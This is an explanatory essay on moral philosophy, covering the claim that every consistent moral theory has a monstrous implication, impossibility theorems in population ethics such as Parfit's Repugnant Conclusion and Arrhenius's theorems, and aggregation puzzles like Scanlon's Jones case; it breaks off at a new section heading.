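# The claim that every consistent moral theory has some monstrous implication

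## What does the claim say?

Moral philosophers propose general theories of right and wrong and test them on cases. A theory that explains well enough why theft and cruelty are wrong may also imply that, in some stranger case, a person ought to do something appalling. Critics count this implication against the theory, and its defenders revise the theory, give it up, or accept the implication. The best-known theories have all faced this problem. Over the past four decades, philosophers have also proved that no theory can meet all the requirements in certain sets, even though each requirement is very plausible. Some conclude that the search for a theory with no appalling implications is hopeless.

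In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2013) called it "a real possibility" that no moral theory can be "both complete and coherent" without giving some verdicts that people find "intuitively intolerable". Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, restates this as the idea that a moral theory must be incomplete, incoherent or intuitively intolerable.

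McMahan arrived there by asking a narrow question, whether the fact that a person would have a good life gives anyone a reason to bring that person into existence. Most people doubt that it does, but McMahan argues that it does. Someone who comes to exist with a good life receives a benefit, though an unusual one, since nobody would have been worse off without it. It is hard to decide how much this benefit should weigh. Suppose one can either create a person who will live eighty good years or save an existing person who will then live two more. If the benefit of being created counts for much at all, creating the new person is the better choice, and hardly anyone can accept that. But giving the benefit very little weight causes trouble in a different case. Suppose one act ensures that a child who will live to 80 is born instead of a different child who would live to 40, while the alternative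 lets a third person, who will exist in any case, live to 65 rather than 60. If the weight is small enough, it is better to give the third person five more years, and McMahan finds that hard to accept too.

He puts no figure on the weight, but arithmetic shows that no single weight avoids both verdicts. Suppose a year of life for a newly created person counts for *w* times as much as a year for someone who will exist anyway. To avoid the first verdict, 80*w* must be less than 2, so *w* must be below 1/40. To avoid the other, 40*w* must be more than 5, so *w* must be above 1/8. McMahan considers adding a second discount for cases where the alternative is that nobody comes to exist, which would make it possible to avoid both verdicts. But if the two extra years are replaced with two months, the second discount has to be far steeper. McMahan offers this as a difficulty, not a proof, so he speaks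 only of a possibility.

### Theories and the evidence for them

A moral theory is a set of principles that settles which acts are right, or which outcomes are better, and explains why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), a good one should have consistent principles and implications, and cover the phenomena it is about. McMahan's terms "coherent" and "complete" correspond roughly to these demands.

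Principles are consistent when they can all be true together. "Never break a promise" and "always prevent a death if you can" are inconsistent because, when only breaking a promise will prevent a death, they forbid and require the same act. A theory is complete when it gives a verdict on every case or, if it ranks outcomes, when it compares every pair of them. "Either choice is permissible" and "these two are equally good" count as verdicts, but giving no answer does not.

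Both demands are needed for McMahan's claim to be interesting. A theory whose only principle is "do not torture people for fun" has no monstrous implications, because it has hardly any implications. Someone could make a complete theory by listing every possible case with the verdict that seems right. The list would explain nothing, but it would contain nothing monstrous, provided that the verdicts were consistent with one another. So if McMahan is right, moral convictions themselves must conflict, and the problem cannot come only from philosophers' taste for short, simple principles.

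Philosophers usually justify counting a conviction against a moral theory by appealing to reflective equilibrium, the method John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, one begins with considered judgments, those a person makes when reasonably well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain from the answer. One then looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgment disagree, one may revise either, and one keeps adjusting until they agree. Even the firmest convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, are only "provisional fixed points". Philosophers call keeping the principle and dropping the judgment "biting the bullet".

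On this method, a monstrous implication is strong evidence against a theory, but other considerations can outweigh it. The judgment that the implication is monstrous must also survive reflection, since many true things sound bad at first. McMahan's claim concerns verdicts that remain intolerable after all the arguments have been heard. Nobody has heard them all, and Rawls doubted that anyone could.

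Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think the belief credible. Peter Singer has argued that some of our strongest reactions are leftovers of evolution with no moral authority, and one study found that the order and wording of cases swayed even professional philosophers. Defenders of testing theories against moral judgments reply that the method can take such findings into account and may lead us to drop the judgments they discredit. That seems fair, but it makes "intolerable" a less settled label, because a verdict that revolts nearly everyone today might revolt fewer people if they understood where their revulsion came from.

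### Two familiar counterexamples

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. In the standard version, a right act produces at least as much total value as any alternative would (Hooker 2018, *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*). Utilitarianism adds that this value is welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them.

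Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism with the example of the utility monster, a creature that gains far more welfare from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Suppose each sacrifice costs its victim 10 units of welfare and gives the monster 100. Total welfare rises by 90 each time, so utilitarianism requires one sacrifice after another until everyone has been sacrificed. Ranking outcomes by average welfare instead does not help, because when the same people exist in both outcomes, the average rises whenever the total does. No such creature exists, but the example is meant to test the utilitarian principle, which is not limited to real creatures. A utilitarian may also reply that we cannot really imagine such a creature.

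Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome. Everyday morality looks deontological in this respect. Hooker gives the example of a job candidate who could get away with spreading lies about a rival, an idea that doesn't even occur to a decent person.

A prohibition with no exceptions can have monstrous implications. In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attacked an unnamed "German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is pursuing is hiding in our house. Kant replied the same year in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He accepted the verdict, calling truthfulness a "sacred unconditional command of reason", and stipulated that the householder cannot avoid answering yes or no. He argued that a lie wrongs mankind in general, even if it wrongs no one in particular,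 because it weakens trust in declarations and so the basis of all contracts. If the truth leads the killer to the friend, Kant considered that harm an accident. But if the householder says the friend has gone, and the friend has in fact slipped out unnoticed and meets the murderer in the street, Kant held that the householder may justly be held responsible for the death.

Few readers have found this persuasive. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, judges the argument from contracts "woefully inadequate". He also points out that the case was a stock example long before Kant, that neither Kant nor Constant mentions a door, and that the essay belongs to the philosophy of law more than to ethics. Still, Timmermann has no doubt that Kant defends an absolute duty here, and by the 1790s Kant held a similar view in ethics, because he thought untruthfulness corrupts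 the speaker.

Timmermann notes that before Kant joined the debate, an anonymous Kantian had written that one not only may but must lie to save the fugitive. So a person can be a deontologist, and even a Kantian, without handing over the fugitive. The monstrous verdict comes from refusing all exceptions, just as feeding the utility monster comes from ranking outcomes by the sum of welfare. A consequentialist who also cares how welfare is distributed need not feed it. Each example counts against a particular theory but not against related ones, though other examples may count against those.

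### Three claims in one

People who say that every consistent moral theory has a monstrous implication may have any of three claims in mind:

- **The track-record claim:** every theory so far proposed has a monstrous implication.
- **The conflict claim:** every possible theory must violate some condition on a given list.
- **The monstrosity claim:** every such violation is monstrous.

The utility monster and the murderer support the track-record claim by induction from a limited sample. That sample consists largely of theories whose inventors wanted them to be simple, and it doesn't rule out a better theory in the future.

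The conflict claim covers even theories that no one has proposed yet, because it can be proved. But each proof is relative to a list of adequacy conditions, which are requirements that any acceptable theory is supposed to meet, and a theorem has no force against someone who doesn't accept all of them. The best-known theorems also concern rankings of outcomes, so they apply to a moral theory only if it contains such a ranking. Most theories do, since few deontologists think that outcomes don't matter at all.

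No theorem can establish the monstrosity claim, because it is a series of moral judgements, one for each condition. McMahan's conclusion depends on these judgements. Suppose there are five conditions, and violating the fifth is not monstrous. Then the theorem does not rule out a complete and consistent theory that violates only the fifth and has no monstrous implications.

It is easy to move from a result about particular axioms to a claim about ethics as a whole. *What if Ethics is Provably Self-Contradictory?*, an online forum question, starts from a single result about populations and grants that one might reject an axiom or accept the conclusion. It then asks what it would mean if ethics as a whole were "fundamentally inconsistent". The result shows that certain axioms lead to a conclusion many people reject, but whether ethics contains all of those axioms is disputed.

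### What an impossibility theorem proves

The logic is easiest to see with three outcomes, A, B and C. Suppose that someone compares them two at a time and finds each of these judgments compelling:

1. A is better than B.
2. B is better than C.
3. C is better than A.

Transitivity is the rule that if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Together with judgments 1 and 2, it implies that A is at least as good as C. This contradicts the third judgment, that C is better than A. The three judgments and transitivity therefore cannot all be true, though any three of the four can be true together.

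That is already a very small impossibility theorem, because no ranking meets all four conditions. The published theorems have the same form, with general principles in place of the single judgments. The hard part is finding a series of outcomes in which one of the principles settles each comparison, until the series returns to an earlier outcome and produces a contradiction. *The Consequentialist Judgment Paradox* (Ionescu 2025) also derives a contradiction from consequentialism, but it does so by having a judge rule on its own rulings and does not depend on conflicting intuitions about what is better.

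The three-outcome proof does not depend on anything about morality, and A, B and C could just as well be wines. The proof is equally valid whether judgment 3 is a faint preference, so that we lose almost nothing by giving it up, or a judgment we could give up only by approving of a massacre. The theorem therefore establishes only the conflict claim.

There are three ways out, and each has its price.

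One response is to reject one of the judgments. Anyone who keeps judgments 1 and 2 along with transitivity must say that A is better than C, not merely equal to it, which reverses judgment 3. The only complete and transitive ranking that reverses none of the three judgments treats all three outcomes as equally good. That ranking still gives up every judgment, though less drastically than reversing it would.

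**Rejecting transitivity** keeps all three judgments, but then each outcome is worse than one of the others. A person who will pay a little for each improvement can trade A for C, C for B, and B for A, and end up back at A with less money.

One can **decline to compare** some of the pairs, but at least two of the three must then go unranked. If one keeps judgments 1 and 2, for example, transitivity implies that A is at least as good as C, so one cannot leave only that pair unranked. This option contradicts none of the original judgments, but one can affirm at most one of them.

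These are McMahan's three options on a smaller scale. Reversing a judgment risks an intolerable verdict, declining to compare means accepting an incomplete theory, and giving up transitivity means giving up coherence, on the usual view of what "better" means.

How bad the first option is depends on which judgment has to be given up, and Moberger gives some reason to worry less. The conditions in real theorems are meant to hold in every possible case, so a single odd counterexample that nobody had thought of can make a condition false even if it is very nearly true, as Newtonian mechanics is. A theory could then violate the condition only in that odd case, where the violation might be merely surprising. Moberger also points out that if a set of conditions is inconsistent, the rest form a valid argument against any one of them. Since this is true of every condition in the set, the argument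 helps only if one condition is clearly less plausible than the others.

Moberger examines a theorem by Gustaf Arrhenius about the ranking of populations. One of its five conditions in effect rules out the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent lives. Many philosophers regard this conclusion as the clearest example of a monstrous implication, but 29 authors have jointly declared that an adequate theory of populations need not avoid it.

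## Can any ranking of populations avoid an appalling result?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit presented the Mere Addition Paradox, an argument that leads from premises most people accept to the Repugnant Conclusion. The paradox belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

Numbers make it easier to follow. Let 0 be the welfare of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and let 100 be the welfare of an excellent life. Lives at 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living. Parfit imagined an existence with nothing bad in it, and nothing good except muzak and potatoes. Now compare three populations:

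| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 100 people at 101, and 9,900 others at 1 | 20,000 | 2 |
| Z | the 10,000 people of A+, all at 3 | 30,000 | 3 |

A+ seems no worse than A, because each of the original people gains a unit of welfare and the 9,900 added people have lives worth living.

Z seems better than A+. The same people exist in both. Moving from A+ to Z takes 98 units from each of the 100 best-off people, or 9,800 in all, and gives 2 units to each of the other 9,900, or 19,800 in all. Z has a higher total and a higher average, and everyone in it is equally well off.

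But if Z is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then by transitivity Z is better than A. So 10,000 people whose lives are barely worth living are better than 100 people whose lives are excellent. The same steps work however large and happy A is, if enough people are added. This is the Repugnant Conclusion. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) states it in general form: for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare, there is a better one whose members all have very low positive welfare.

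In Parfit's original version, the first 100 people stay at 100 when the others are added. Some philosophers reply that A+ is then worse than A because it introduces inequality. That reply is harder to make here, because everyone who exists in both outcomes is better off in A+. Thomas proves this version of the paradox in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. He notes that if we assume only that A+ is "not worse" than A, which allows the two to be incomparable, the argument shows only that A is not at least as good as Z, rather than that Z is better than A. Even this weaker conclusion contradicts the view that A is better than Z.

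### The total, average and critical-level views

The total view ranks populations by the sum of their welfare. Every step of the paradox follows from this view, even when the populations are small. In an example from Sakamoto (2022), *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, the total view ranks a population of 101 people at welfare 1 above one of ten people at welfare 10.

The total view also implies what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of excellent lives, and any number of people in torment, there is a better population made up of those tormented people and enough lives barely worth living. If 1,000 people are at -100, their welfare sums to -100,000. Adding 110,001 people at 1 brings the total to 10,001, more than the 10,000 in A.

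The average view ranks populations by their average welfare, so it puts A far above Z. But on this view, it is better to add one tormented person to A than 100 people whose lives are worth living. Adding one person at -100 lowers the average to 9,900/101, or about 98, while adding 100 people at 1 lowers it to 10,100/200, or 50.5. Even adding 100 people at 90, whose lives are nearly as good as anyone's, would lower the average to 95, so adding the tormented person would still be better.

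This is an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion, named in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000), that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone who already exists. Parfit had found an implication of the average view that is just as bad. If everyone suffers terribly, and any children they have will suffer slightly less, the view implies that it would be better to have the children, because they would raise the average.

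Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed a different repair, which sets a critical level above zero and subtracts it from each person's welfare before adding up the total. A life below the critical level makes the outcome worse, even if it is worth living. With the level at 5, each life at 3 contributes -2, so Z is worth -20,000 and A is worth 9,500. A+ is worth even less than Z, at -30,000. This view therefore rejects the paradox's assumption that A+ is no worse than A.

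This view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Ten people at -100 contribute 10 × (-105), or -1,050, while a thousand people at 1 contribute 1,000 × (-4), or -4,000, so on this view it is better to add the ten people in torment. This holds even if nobody else exists, since a world containing only the ten would be better than one containing only the thousand.

No choice of critical level lets a critical-level view avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) combines two earlier results to show that such a view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the level is positive, and the Sadistic Conclusion only if it is zero.

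### Compromise views

Perhaps the total and average views fail because each is too simple. Several philosophers and economists have proposed rankings that work like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. Yew-Kwang Ng's version multiplies average welfare by a factor that rises more and more slowly as the population grows and never passes a fixed limit. The factor for *n* people is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹, where *k* is between 0 and 1.

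Arrhenius tries it with *k* = 0.9 and one person at 100. If we add two people at 1, the average is 34 and the factor is 2.71, so the value is about 92. If we instead add one person at -1, the average is 49.5 and the factor is 1.9, so the value is about 94. By this measure, adding the one unhappy person is better than adding two people with positive welfare.

Theodore Sider's version ranks people from best off to worst off and gives each successive person with positive welfare less weight. It allows mere addition, but it favours inequality. If each weight is 0.9 times the one before (*k* = 0.9), two people at 50 are worth 50 + 45, or 95. One person at 59.5 and another at 40 are worth 59.5 + 36, or 95.5, even though their total welfare is lower. This sort of problem is why Sider doesn't endorse the theory.

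Bossert and colleagues show that, within a broad class of rankings, every ranking that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion. The class consists of rankings that value *n* people at the same welfare level *a* by a formula *f*(*n*)(*a* - *c*), where *c* is a fixed reference level and *f* never decreases as the population grows. It includes the total, average and critical-level views, as well as Ng's and Sider's. The result requires one mild assumption, roughly that any inequality within a fixed group stops mattering once enough other people exist.

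Sakamoto does find a ranking outside this family that avoids both. It scores a population by adding two terms. The first rises with everyone's welfare but has an upper bound. The second is the geometric mean of welfare (the *n*th root of everyone's welfare multiplied together), and it is set to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or negative. Suppose the first term always lies between -1 and 1. Then 100 people at 100 have a score of at least 99. Now add one person at 0 and raise everyone else to a million. The second term is now zero, so the new population scores at most 1. Adding one neutral life makes things far worse, however much the others gain. Sakamoto doesn't regard the ranking as an acceptable solution, because trying to avoid further undesirable conclusions as well leads to new impossibility results.

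### Arrhenius's theorems

Failures like these suggest that the fault lies in the requirements, not the theories. Arrhenius proved this in 2000 by showing that any ranking based only on welfare that meets three modest conditions must imply at least one of three conclusions: the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.

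That proof assumes that the ranking is complete. Somebody who declines to compare excellent lives with a multitude of barely good ones can therefore escape it. Arrhenius doubted that a theory concerned only with welfare could explain why such populations should be incomparable, but he went on to look for a theorem that didn't need the assumption. His 2011 theorem, which he later labelled the Sixth, has five conditions:

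1. **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, then the first is better.
2. **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A slight gain for one person, however badly off, does not outweigh raising enough other people from barely good lives to excellent ones.
3. **Non-Elitism.** A slight gain for one better-off person does not outweigh larger gains for enough people who are worse off.
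4. **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of people at some negative welfare level such that adding them is never better than adding people with positive welfare, however many.
5. **Weak Quality Addition.** Whoever else exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of barely good ones.

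Arrhenius needs something like the second condition to rule out maximin, which ranks populations only by the welfare of their worst-off person. Maximin avoids the Repugnant, Sadistic and anti-egalitarian conclusions of the 2000 theorem by ranking a population of a billion excellent lives and one slightly bad life below one of a billion and one lives barely worth living.

The fifth condition replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion used in earlier theorems. This makes the theorem stronger, because it assumes less. A person can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion, for instance by giving suffering more weight than happiness. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one also challenges that person's view.

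The proof builds a chain of populations. In the table, each is at least as good as the one before:

| Step | Population | Condition used |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 people at 100, 100 at 3 | |
| 1 | 190 at 100, 10 at -100 | General Non-Extreme Priority, many times |
| 2 | 190 at 100, 19,810 at 1 | Weak Non-Sadism |
| 3 | 20,000 at 2 | Non-Elitism, many times |
| 4 | 20,000 at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance |
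| 5 | 90 at 100, 19,900 at 3, 10 at -100 | General Non-Extreme Priority, many times |

In step 1, the welfare of ten people falls from 3 to -100 while that of ninety others rises from 3 to 100. No condition allows this in a single move, but General Non-Extreme Priority allows one person to fall slightly if enough others rise to excellent lives, and a long enough series of slight falls ends in torment. Step 2 replaces the ten people in torment with 19,810 people whose lives are barely good. In step 3, the best-off people fall to 2, again a little at a time, while the others rise to the same level. Step 4 makes everyone better off, so the resulting population is strictly better than the previous one. Step 5 repeats the trade from step 1.

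By transitivity, the last population is better than the first. Both contain ninety people at 100 and a hundred at 3. To these, the first population adds ten excellent lives, and the last adds ten lives of torment and 19,800 barely good ones. Adding the tormented and barely good lives is therefore better than adding the excellent ones, which contradicts Weak Quality Addition.

The figures are only illustrative. The conditions guarantee that suitable numbers exist, but they would be enormous. Bringing one person down from 100 to 2 one unit at a time would require the group to double 98 times, to about 3 × 10²⁹ people, even if each fall needed only one other person to rise in compensation.

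Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof, and the example shows roughly where it lies. The ninety excellent lives in the background are meant to compensate for the ten in torment, and more torment would need a larger background. Arrhenius's wording of the fifth condition lets the amount of suffering depend on the background, so a defender of the condition could always answer by naming more suffering. The proof is valid if the condition instead requires some fixed amount of suffering to work for every background. Thomas thinks that violating this slightly stronger condition is "not much less 'repugnant'", which seems right, though he admits the difference between the two versions is hard to grasp.

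The theorem also holds for partial rankings, because no step in its proof requires every pair of populations to be comparable. Doubting that we can measure welfare precisely doesn't help either. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility result about combining individual rankings into a social one can be avoided once we can compare how well off different people are, but Arrhenius points out that his theorem holds even if we have all the information about people's welfare that we could want.

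The remaining question is whether giving up any one of the five conditions would be monstrous. Giving up Egalitarian Dominance or Weak Non-Sadism seems monstrous, but giving up General Non-Extreme Priority is less clearly so. Some people believe that relieving the worst suffering comes before everything else, and they might find a theory that violates this condition severe but not intolerable. They would have to hold, though, that making one person's torment imperceptibly milder is better than raising billions of people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.

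### Do small steps connect all lives?

Steps 1, 3 and 5 assume that a finite series of slight changes leads from an excellent life to a barely good one, and from there to a terrible one. Philosophers now call this assumption Finite Fine-Grainedness. Thomas suggests thinking of each change as worth about as much as eating one gram of chocolate. In *Some possibilities in population axiology*, Thomas (2018) argues that Arrhenius's theorems fall short of their goal. In *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, Carlson (2015) constructs a ranking that meets all five conditions of the 2011 theorem by giving up Finite Fine-Grainedness.

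Carlson describes each life with two numbers. The first measures higher goods, and the second lower goods such as mild pleasures. We compare lives by the first number and use the second only to break ties, so no quantity of lower goods can make up for even the smallest loss of higher ones. An excellent life might be (10, 0), a barely good one (0, 3), and a terrible one (-10, 0). A population's value is the sum of its members' pairs, and we compare populations in the same way.

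Ten excellent lives add up to (100, 0). Ten terrible lives and any number of barely good ones add up to a pair whose first number is -100, whatever the second is. So adding the excellent lives is always better, and Weak Quality Addition holds. The proof fails because a slight change affects only the second number. Repeated slight changes can lower a life from (0, 3) to (0, 2), (0, -50) or (0, -1,000,000) without ever making it terrible. General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism are both true on this view, but applying them repeatedly doesn't lead to steps 1, 3 or 5.

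Carlson doesn't think this simple theory is correct, but he finds the idea behind it plausible. Suppose one life contains a second of mild pleasure and nothing else, another contains two seconds, and so on. If each second adds the same amount, and small steps connect all lives, then a long enough life of mild pleasure is as good for the person as the best life you can imagine. Parfit denied this, because he thought a century of ecstasy would be better than an eternity of muzak and potatoes. Carlson also suggests that a very good life may need several kinds of good, such as friendship, knowledge and beauty. More seconds of mild pleasure can always improve an impoverished life a little, but making it excellent requires adding a new kind of good at some point, and perhaps that can never be a small change.

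The best objection to this approach concerns pain. We can make one second of an excellent life very slightly more painful, or extend the life by a second of pain. Each change seems small, but enough of them turn any life into an arbitrarily long one of constant torture. Carlson has replied that a little extra pain may sometimes cross a threshold and cause a sharp drop in welfare. For example, the pain might destroy a great good, such as a person's capacity to enjoy friendship. But such goods seem to fade gradually as pain increases. If agony wipes out the enjoyment of friendship, slightly milder agony should leave very little of it.

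Even if the objection fails, the view has drawbacks. In the Mere Addition Paradox it ranks A+ above Z, because the hundred best-off people lose their higher goods in the move to Z and the other 9,900 gain only lower ones. The ranking would be the same if 9,900 billion people gained. Carlson defends such verdicts with a case in which each of the many gains only an extra second of mild pleasure, and it is easy to agree with him there. It is harder to agree when each person gains years of relief from boredom and poverty, provided that these count only as lower goods. Some people will find the verdict in that case intolerable, while others will think it merely elitist.

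*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* also tries to close the gap, by reworking Arrhenius's theorems so that they apply to views like Carlson's. It replaces the small losses in the original conditions with small chances of a large loss. Even if no series of small steps leads from an excellent life to a barely good one, small increases in risk can lead from no chance of losing the excellent life to certainty of losing it. Somebody who puts higher goods first must then say that a one-in-a-billion risk to one person's higher goods outweighs a certain small benefit to any number of other people. Carlson's reply is therefore weaker in practice, where we never know exactly what will happen.

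### Can adding good lives make things worse?

A more popular response to the paradox is to deny that A+ is at least as good as A. Perhaps almost everyone in a good world should have an excellent life, and adding many drab lives makes it worse, even if those lives are worth living. The average and critical-level views both imply something like this. Weak Non-Sadism looks like a good answer because it allows that adding good lives can be bad, as long as it is never worse than adding a large enough amount of torment.

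Tomi Francis's *Repugnance without Mere Addition*, which the philosophers' directory PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Economics and Philosophy*, argues that even this assumes too much. Anyone who blocks the paradox by denying that A+ is at least as good as A must hold that A together with enough barely good lives is worse than Z, however splendid A was. But if A contains a trillion excellent lives for each person in a group in torment, A together with that group still seems no worse than Z. On this view, then, adding the barely good lives is worse than adding the lives in torment. So a person who holds it already has a reason to reject Weak Non-Sadism, however plausible that principle looked at first.

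Francis therefore proves a new theorem, the Additive Impossibility Result, which replaces that condition with a weaker one. Under the weaker condition, some population of only terrible lives is worse than every population of only good lives. Nobody else exists in either case, so the good lives are not being added to a population that is already very well off. The critical-level view violates even this condition, as the earlier example of ten people at -100 and a thousand at 1 showed.

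To make up for the weaker condition, Francis has to strengthen another. The ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion must now hold even when other people exist whom the choice doesn't affect. He asks us to compare a future in which our descendants have excellent lives with a drab future in which far more of them have lives barely worth living. Suppose some aliens in a remote part of the universe will exist either way. It would be strange if learning about them made us think the drab future was better.

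The average view avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion when nobody else exists, but not when there are aliens. Suppose 1,000 aliens have a welfare of -10. Adding ten people at 100 brings the average up to about -8.9. Adding ten people at -100 and 20,000 at 1 brings it up to about 0.4. So on the average view the second addition is better.

The Additive Impossibility Result makes the second escape much less attractive, because anyone who takes it must now give up a condition that doesn't depend on mere addition. It doesn't do the same to the first escape, because the proof still assumes that small steps connect all lives, which Francis defends with the argument about pain. He also shows that it is harder than Arrhenius supposed to accept the Repugnant Conclusion without the Very Repugnant one. Step 5 of the proof above started with 20,000 people at 3 and ended with ten of them in torment and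 ninety with excellent lives. Step 3 can then bring the ninety down again in exchange for a tiny gain to enough of the others. These trades concern a fixed group of people, and anyone who accepts both them and the Repugnant Conclusion is committed to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Francis would accept it, and some philosophers defend doing so on other grounds.

### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that "better than" may not be transitive. One could then keep every judgment in the paradox: A is better than Z, Z is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A. Arrhenius is inclined to agree with John Broome that transitivity is part of what "better" means, but his argument doesn't depend on this. If the word "better" causes the trouble, one can ask instead which outcome there is most reason to hope for, and it is not obvious that this relation has to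 be transitive.

The Additive Impossibility Result assumes only that no series of populations, each better than the last, returns to where it began, which is a weaker assumption than transitivity. A person whose preferences run in such a circle can lose money by trading around it. To avoid this, the person must sometimes let earlier choices affect later ones, and so must at some point choose against one of the judgments in the circle. That choice may well be the one that brings about the drab population. So a person who gives up transitivity can keep all the judgments, but can't sensibly act on all of them.

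A middle way keeps transitivity but holds that some of the populations are incomparable. This is quite appealing in the paradox, where A+ might be neither better nor worse than A, nor equally good. It helps less with the 2011 theorem, because one must still deny some instance of a condition such as Non-Elitism. That would mean denying, for example, that giving real benefits to billions of people is at least as good as giving a slight benefit to one person who is already better off than they are. Calling the two incomparable is only a little less shocking than calling the slight benefit better.

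### From outcomes to actions

These theorems concern which outcomes are better. Somebody who thinks that morality is about how we should act might conclude that they are beside the point. Arrhenius replies that one can prove similar theorems directly about action, without using transitivity. The three populations of the paradox show how such a proof might go. Suppose that you must choose one of them, and make three assumptions:

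- Choosing Z is wrong, because A is available.
- If choosing Z is wrong, then choosing A+ is wrong too, since the same people exist in Z and are better off on the whole.
- If choosing A+ is wrong, then choosing A is wrong too, since everyone in A would be better off in A+.

It follows that whatever you choose is wrong, so we have a moral dilemma instead of a circular ranking of outcomes.

But the conditions about action are easier to reject than those about outcomes. Carlson denies the second kind, for the same reason that he denies that Z is better than A+. The third assumption can also be questioned. If choosing A+ is wrong, that may be because 9,900 people would then live at 1 when they could have lived at 3. Those people don't exist in A, so nobody can make this complaint against choosing A. The drawback is that whether choosing A+ is wrong then depends on whether Z was also available.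 Many deontologists willingly accept this, since they already think that what we owe to people depends on what else we could have done for them.

A theorem about outcomes constrains a theory of right action only to the extent that outcomes matter in that theory. In most theories they matter to some extent. A government choosing between two energy policies that violate nobody's rights still needs some view about which future would be better. Recognising other values alongside welfare, such as liberty or desert, does not exempt a theory from the theorem. Arrhenius's conditions apply when other things are equal, so we can suppose that the populations are equally free and equally deserving.

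Climate policy is where the dispute seems to matter most in practice, because it affects how many people will live and how well. But much of that policy arguably doesn't depend on the dispute. If every plausible ranking has some repugnant instance, as the average view does once we add the aliens, then the Repugnant Conclusion gives us no reason to choose one ranking over another, and policymakers need not wait for philosophers to find one that avoids it. Besides, when two policies lead to equally large populations, the total, average and critical-level views always rank them the same way. A measure that protects future people from floods and famine without changing their number is better on all three. The argument doesn't hold when policies change the size of the population. If one policy leads to ten billion people living well and another to twelve billion living slightly less well, the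 total and average views may rank them differently, and a government that has to choose between them can't avoid the dispute.

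## Can many small benefits outweigh one grave harm?

A puzzle very similar to the paradoxes of population ethics arises when the same people exist whatever we do, and we only have to decide whom to help. So the paradoxes may not be due to how rarely we have to compare populations of different sizes.

T. M. Scanlon describes the best-known case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. We can't free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and millions of people are watching a World Cup match that will last another hour. His injury won't get worse if we wait, but the pain will go on. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching, and hardly anyone disagrees.

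A theory that always adds up benefits and harms across people implies that enough small benefits can outweigh one grave harm. Suppose rescuing Jones from an hour of agony would make viewers miss fifteen minutes of football, and his agony is a million times as bad as one viewer's loss. On such a theory, he should wait for rescue if more than a million people are watching. If his agony is worse than that, the audience just has to be larger. A deontologist's prohibition on harming people doesn't settle the matter either, because leaving Jones where he is wouldn't be attacking him.

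### Refusing to add

The most direct way to protect Jones is to refuse to add up different people's gains and losses. John Taurek took this view in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He denied that five deaths are worse than one, because each death is terrible for the person who dies, but nobody suffers all five. *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (Muñoz 2022) quotes his reasoning. Taurek would not call the five deaths worse without explaining "to whom or for whom" they were worse. So if we can rescue either five strangers or one other, his view gives us no reason to rescue the five rather than the one, and he would have tossed a coin. The same goes for a million strangers and one. Most people find this at least as hard to accept as leaving Jones in pain.

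Muñoz argues that Taurek must also give up transitivity. Suppose Aaron and Alex each need half of our supply of a drug, while Betty needs all of it. For Taurek, saving Aaron alone is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving both Aaron and Alex. By transitivity, saving Aaron alone is then as good as saving Aaron and Alex. But even Taurek should agree that saving both is better, since it is better for Alex and worse for nobody. Some of Taurek's defenders reply that saving Aaron alone wastes half the drug, which makes it worse than saving Betty. Muñoz answers with a larger case in which all the problematic options waste some of the drug. He doesn't think this refutes Taurek's view, as long as the value of an outcome has a separate dimension for each person rather than a single total.

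Frances Kamm has suggested avoiding the coin toss by balancing equal claims against each other instead of adding them up. The one stranger's claim balances the claim of one of the five, which leaves four unbalanced claims in favor of saving the five. But this works only for equal harms. Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) uses the name Anti-Aggregation for the view that we should always satisfy the strongest claim, however many people have weaker ones. On that view, we must save one person from death rather than a million from paralysis.

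### From a death to a headache

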